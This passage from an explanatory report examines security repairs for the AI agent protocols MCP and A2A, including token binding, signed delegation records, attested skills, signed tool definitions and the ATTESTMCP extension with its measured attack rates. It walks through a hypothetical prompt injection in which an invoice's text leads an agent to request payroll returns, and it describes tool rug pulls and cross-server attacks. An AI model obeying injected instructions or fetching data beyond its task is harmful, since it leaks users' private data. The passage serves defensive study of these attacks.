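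Tying the token to its holder goes further. In Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the client has a private key, and the login service puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. The client uses the private key to sign a short proof for each request, and the service receiving the request rejects the token if the proof doesn't match. The invoice checker could still copy the register agent's token, and someone else could find it in a log, but neither could use it without the private key.

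DPoP doesn't establish who owns a key. The IETF's *OAuth DPoP* (2022), a late draft of the standard, states that the method isn't used to authenticate clients. The delegation record therefore has to name the register agent's key. Otherwise the invoice checker could supply its own key and receive a credential that only it can use.

Neither restriction stops someone from misleading the credential's rightful holder. The invoice checker could ask the register agent for extra lookups, and the register agent would sign the requests with its own key. A narrow scope and a short lifetime limit the harm, but these requests would pass every check on the credential.

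### A correct record of an unwanted request

Suppose all three changes are in force and every agent is honest. The supplier's invoice includes a notice that nobody can validate it without the customer's payroll tax returns.

1. The assistant sends the invoice to the invoice checker, with a signed record that names the manager.
2. The invoice checker's model takes the notice as a fact about its task. It asks the register agent to fetch the returns from the furniture maker's tax account.
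3. The register agent asks for a login with the scope "read payroll returns".
4. The request reaches the manager. The record names the right user, agents, task and recipient, and every signature is valid.
5. If she approves, the register agent fetches the returns and sends them to the invoice checker. The payroll data has left the company.

The scope is the manager's only clue that something is wrong, since checking a timber invoice wouldn't normally require payroll returns. The record is still an improvement, because A2A doesn't currently require the request to show her who wants the login, but it doesn't contain the supplier's sentence that caused the request. Adding a "reason" field wouldn't help much, because the invoice checker's model would probably fill it with the supplier's claim. If the invoice checker's software used information-flow control, it could report that its model had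 read untrusted text, but the furniture maker would have to trust that report.

The manager sees the request only because the register agent lacks permission to read the returns. If an agent already had that permission, the supplier's notice could lead it to read them without asking her.

### Third parties that vouch for skills

An A2A agent can list any skill on its card, even one it lacks. Under Lotfi and colleagues' proposal, a third party could sign a statement that links a skill to a particular agent, its signing key and a period of validity. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to verify the statement with a key from its own list of trusted attesters. It must not accept a key fetched from an address on the card, because a fraudster could control that address.

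If the furniture maker required such a statement for payroll audits, its assistant wouldn't send the payroll file to the fraudster's agent. But the proposal defines only the format of the statement and leaves the tests behind it undefined. An operator could also pass an honest assessment and replace the agent's model the next day, and A2A's opaque execution would hide the change. An invoice can still mislead a competent, properly attested agent.

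A2A's extension mechanism could carry these statements. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an agent can mark an extension as required, which obliges clients to comply with it. But a fraudulent agent would leave the extension out, so to guard against fraud, the client has to require the attestation.

### What the formal checks establish

Adding these repairs to Lotfi and colleagues' formal models removed the violations. The researchers modeled conversation ownership and skill claims in Alloy, and delegation records in TLA+.

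This is good evidence that the missing rules caused the violations. It's weaker evidence about deployments, because such tools search only small systems. The result for skills also shows at most that clients delegate to attested agents, not that the attesters are right.

Lotfi and colleagues also chose not to use ProVerif, a tool that tests protocols against an attacker who controls the network, because their adversary follows the protocol's rules. The checks therefore don't show that the signed records would withstand forgery or replay by an attacker who breaks those rules. The researchers did not verify the repairs for the other eight flaws, and have not yet assessed whether any of those repairs would break existing A2A software.

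### Signed, versioned tool definitions

The comparable proposal for MCP is that publishers should sign each tool's name, description, schema and version number. A client that pins definitions can already detect a change. A signature adds evidence of who made it, so someone who broke into the web reader's server without the vendor's signing key couldn't publish a new description with a valid signature. Another server also couldn't pass off its own tool as the vendor's by copying the name.

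The signature doesn't help if the vendor turns dishonest, because the vendor can sign a poisoned description as version 2. Like pinning, it doesn't cover the tool's results or behaviour, although the vendor could cover the behaviour by signing the code too.

SecureW2's *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, a vendor's guide, notes that a standard MCP tool listing has no hash, signed version or anything else that a client could compare with what it approved. An individual draft at the IETF would add signed definitions and a way to detect rug pulls. *SMCP* proposes something similar as a layer on top of unchanged MCP. It also gives each agent a signed "passport" and lets servers set a minimum trust level from 0 to 4.

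Companies don't have to wait for a new protocol to pin definitions. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a gateway that does it for them.

### ATTESTMCP: several repairs tested together

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, combined several changes to MCP in an extension called ATTESTMCP and measured the effect on attacks. It has four main parts:

- *Capability certificates.* An outside authority signs a list of the MCP features a server may offer, such as "tools" or "resources".
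- *Message authentication.* Each message carries a code computed with a secret key, plus a timestamp and a random number that prevent replay.
- *Origin tags.* The client marks requests that come from a server, so that they can't pass for the user's. This concerns sampling, an MCP feature that lets a server ask the client's model to generate text.
- *Isolation.* The user must approve any flow of data from one server to another.

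The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios on five MCP servers, one of which they had built to be hostile. They adapted 710 scenarios from the benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo and wrote the other 137 themselves. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are all old models now.

| Attack | Success with plain MCP | Success with ATTESTMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved data | 47.8% | 18.4% |
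| Manipulated tool response | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Spread from one server to another | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| All attacks | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The reduction is large, but the cryptography may not have caused most of it. A valid message code shows that a response came from the web reader, but the text could still be unsafe. When the researchers tested the same tools without MCP, 26.4% of attacks succeeded. Only 12.4% succeeded with ATTESTMCP, so it seems to do more than repair weaknesses specific to MCP. The approval step is the most likely reason, but the researchers didn't test each part separately.

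It is also unclear how much ATTESTMCP reduces the agent's usefulness. In a separate comparison, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time without isolation, and the agent completed 94.2% of its tasks. These rates fell to 31.7% and 87.4% when the user had to approve each flow, and to 8.7% and 61.8% when the client blocked every flow. ATTESTMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, yet its reported rate for these attacks is 8.7%, and the paper doesn't explain why this matches the rate for blocking every flow. If the main test did block every flow, its 12.4% result came with the lower completion rate of 61.8%.

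The researchers didn't try attacks designed to get around ATTESTMCP, and they assumed that users read each approval request carefully. They attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to hostile text in legitimately retrieved content, a problem they say no protocol change can solve.

The certificates provide limited information about what a server can do and whether its developer is trustworthy. A certificate that permits "tools" would cover both a file reader and a payment tool. To get a certificate, a commercial server's operator proves control of a web domain, and an open-source developer proves ownership of a package account. The developer of postmark-mcp, the package that secretly copied users' emails, could presumably have proved ownership of the package account.

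### What MCP and A2A have adopted

Very little of this was compulsory by late 2026:

| Change | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Owners for stored conversations or data | Guidance tells servers to check who owns a handle | No rule for conversations |
| Signed delegation records | Planned | None |
| Tokens limited to one recipient | Required where a server uses MCP's authorization | No rule for credentials passed along a chain |
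| Tokens limited to one holder | Planned | No rule for credentials passed along a chain |
| Attested skills or capabilities | None | None, though operators can sign their cards |
| Signed tool definitions | None | Not applicable |

MCP's July 2026 revision weakened one attack that ATTESTMCP addresses. According to the Model Context Protocol, sampling is now deprecated, and a server can ask for it only in reply to a request from the client. Sampling still works during a transition of at least a year. The revision also documents how to attach trace identifiers to messages so a company can link log entries from different systems. These identifiers could help an investigator, but they aren't signed and don't show who authorized anything.

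*MCP's Auth Hardening*, an analysis by the vendor Tigera, concludes that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification still doesn't cover agent identity, delegation or audit. MCP's maintainers largely agree about the first two. In an August 2026 post, they described MCP's authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser", which doesn't suit an agent acting for an absent user or giving a subagent narrower authority. They plan to finish a specification for DPoP and to support delegation through token exchange.

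Those plans will take a while. The Model Context Protocol roadmap of 16 November 2026, which is explicitly not a commitment, moved the next release from December to 30 March 2027. The working group on agent identity was still forming.

No fix for A2A's conversation and identity flaws has been confirmed. Several IETF drafts cover parts of the problem. *AIPF* (IETF, 2026), an individual draft, outlines an architecture in which agents from different organisations authorize delegation chains. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026) proposes packaging a token together with the proof of its holder. Neither is a standard, and Zhang's draft on the limitations of existing protocols has expired.

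### The objections

Compatibility is the hardest practical problem. If a signature is optional, an attacker can leave it out. Maloyan and Namiot let clients accept unsigned servers with a warning during the transition, and have them warn the user if a server stops presenting credentials. This protects established connections but not the first one. Of the 127 installation guides they surveyed, 73% told users to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. Making signatures compulsory would protect the first connection too, but it would cut off every server that hadn't upgraded. MCP's maintainers sometimes accept that kind of disruption, as when they removed sessions.

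The cryptography adds little delay. ATTESTMCP added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message when the client had to validate a certificate, and 2.4 milliseconds once it had stored the result. A model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond. Waiting for the manager to approve a data flow would take much longer, and the measurements don't include it. Token exchange would add a request to a login service at each step of the chain, but Lotfi and colleagues don't report how long those requests take.

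Delegation records also reveal business relationships. The tax service would learn which company checks the furniture maker's invoices, and the furniture maker would learn which subcontractors the invoice checker uses. A2A's opaque execution was meant to let companies keep such details private. A login service could replace the manager's name with a pseudonym that only the service can trace, and encrypt the list of earlier agents so that only the manager can read it. But the tax service would then have less information to judge the request.

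Attesters would gain a lot of power, because an agent that can't get an attestation could lose its customers. Maloyan and Namiot prefer several authorities that recognise one another, run by companies such as Anthropic, Cursor and JetBrains. This avoids a single point of failure, but those companies might end up certifying servers that compete with their own products. If each client chooses its own attesters, as Lotfi and colleagues propose, no single authority can shut an agent out everywhere. A small company like the furniture maker would probably keep the list of attesters that came with its assistant, which would give much of that power to the assistant's developer.
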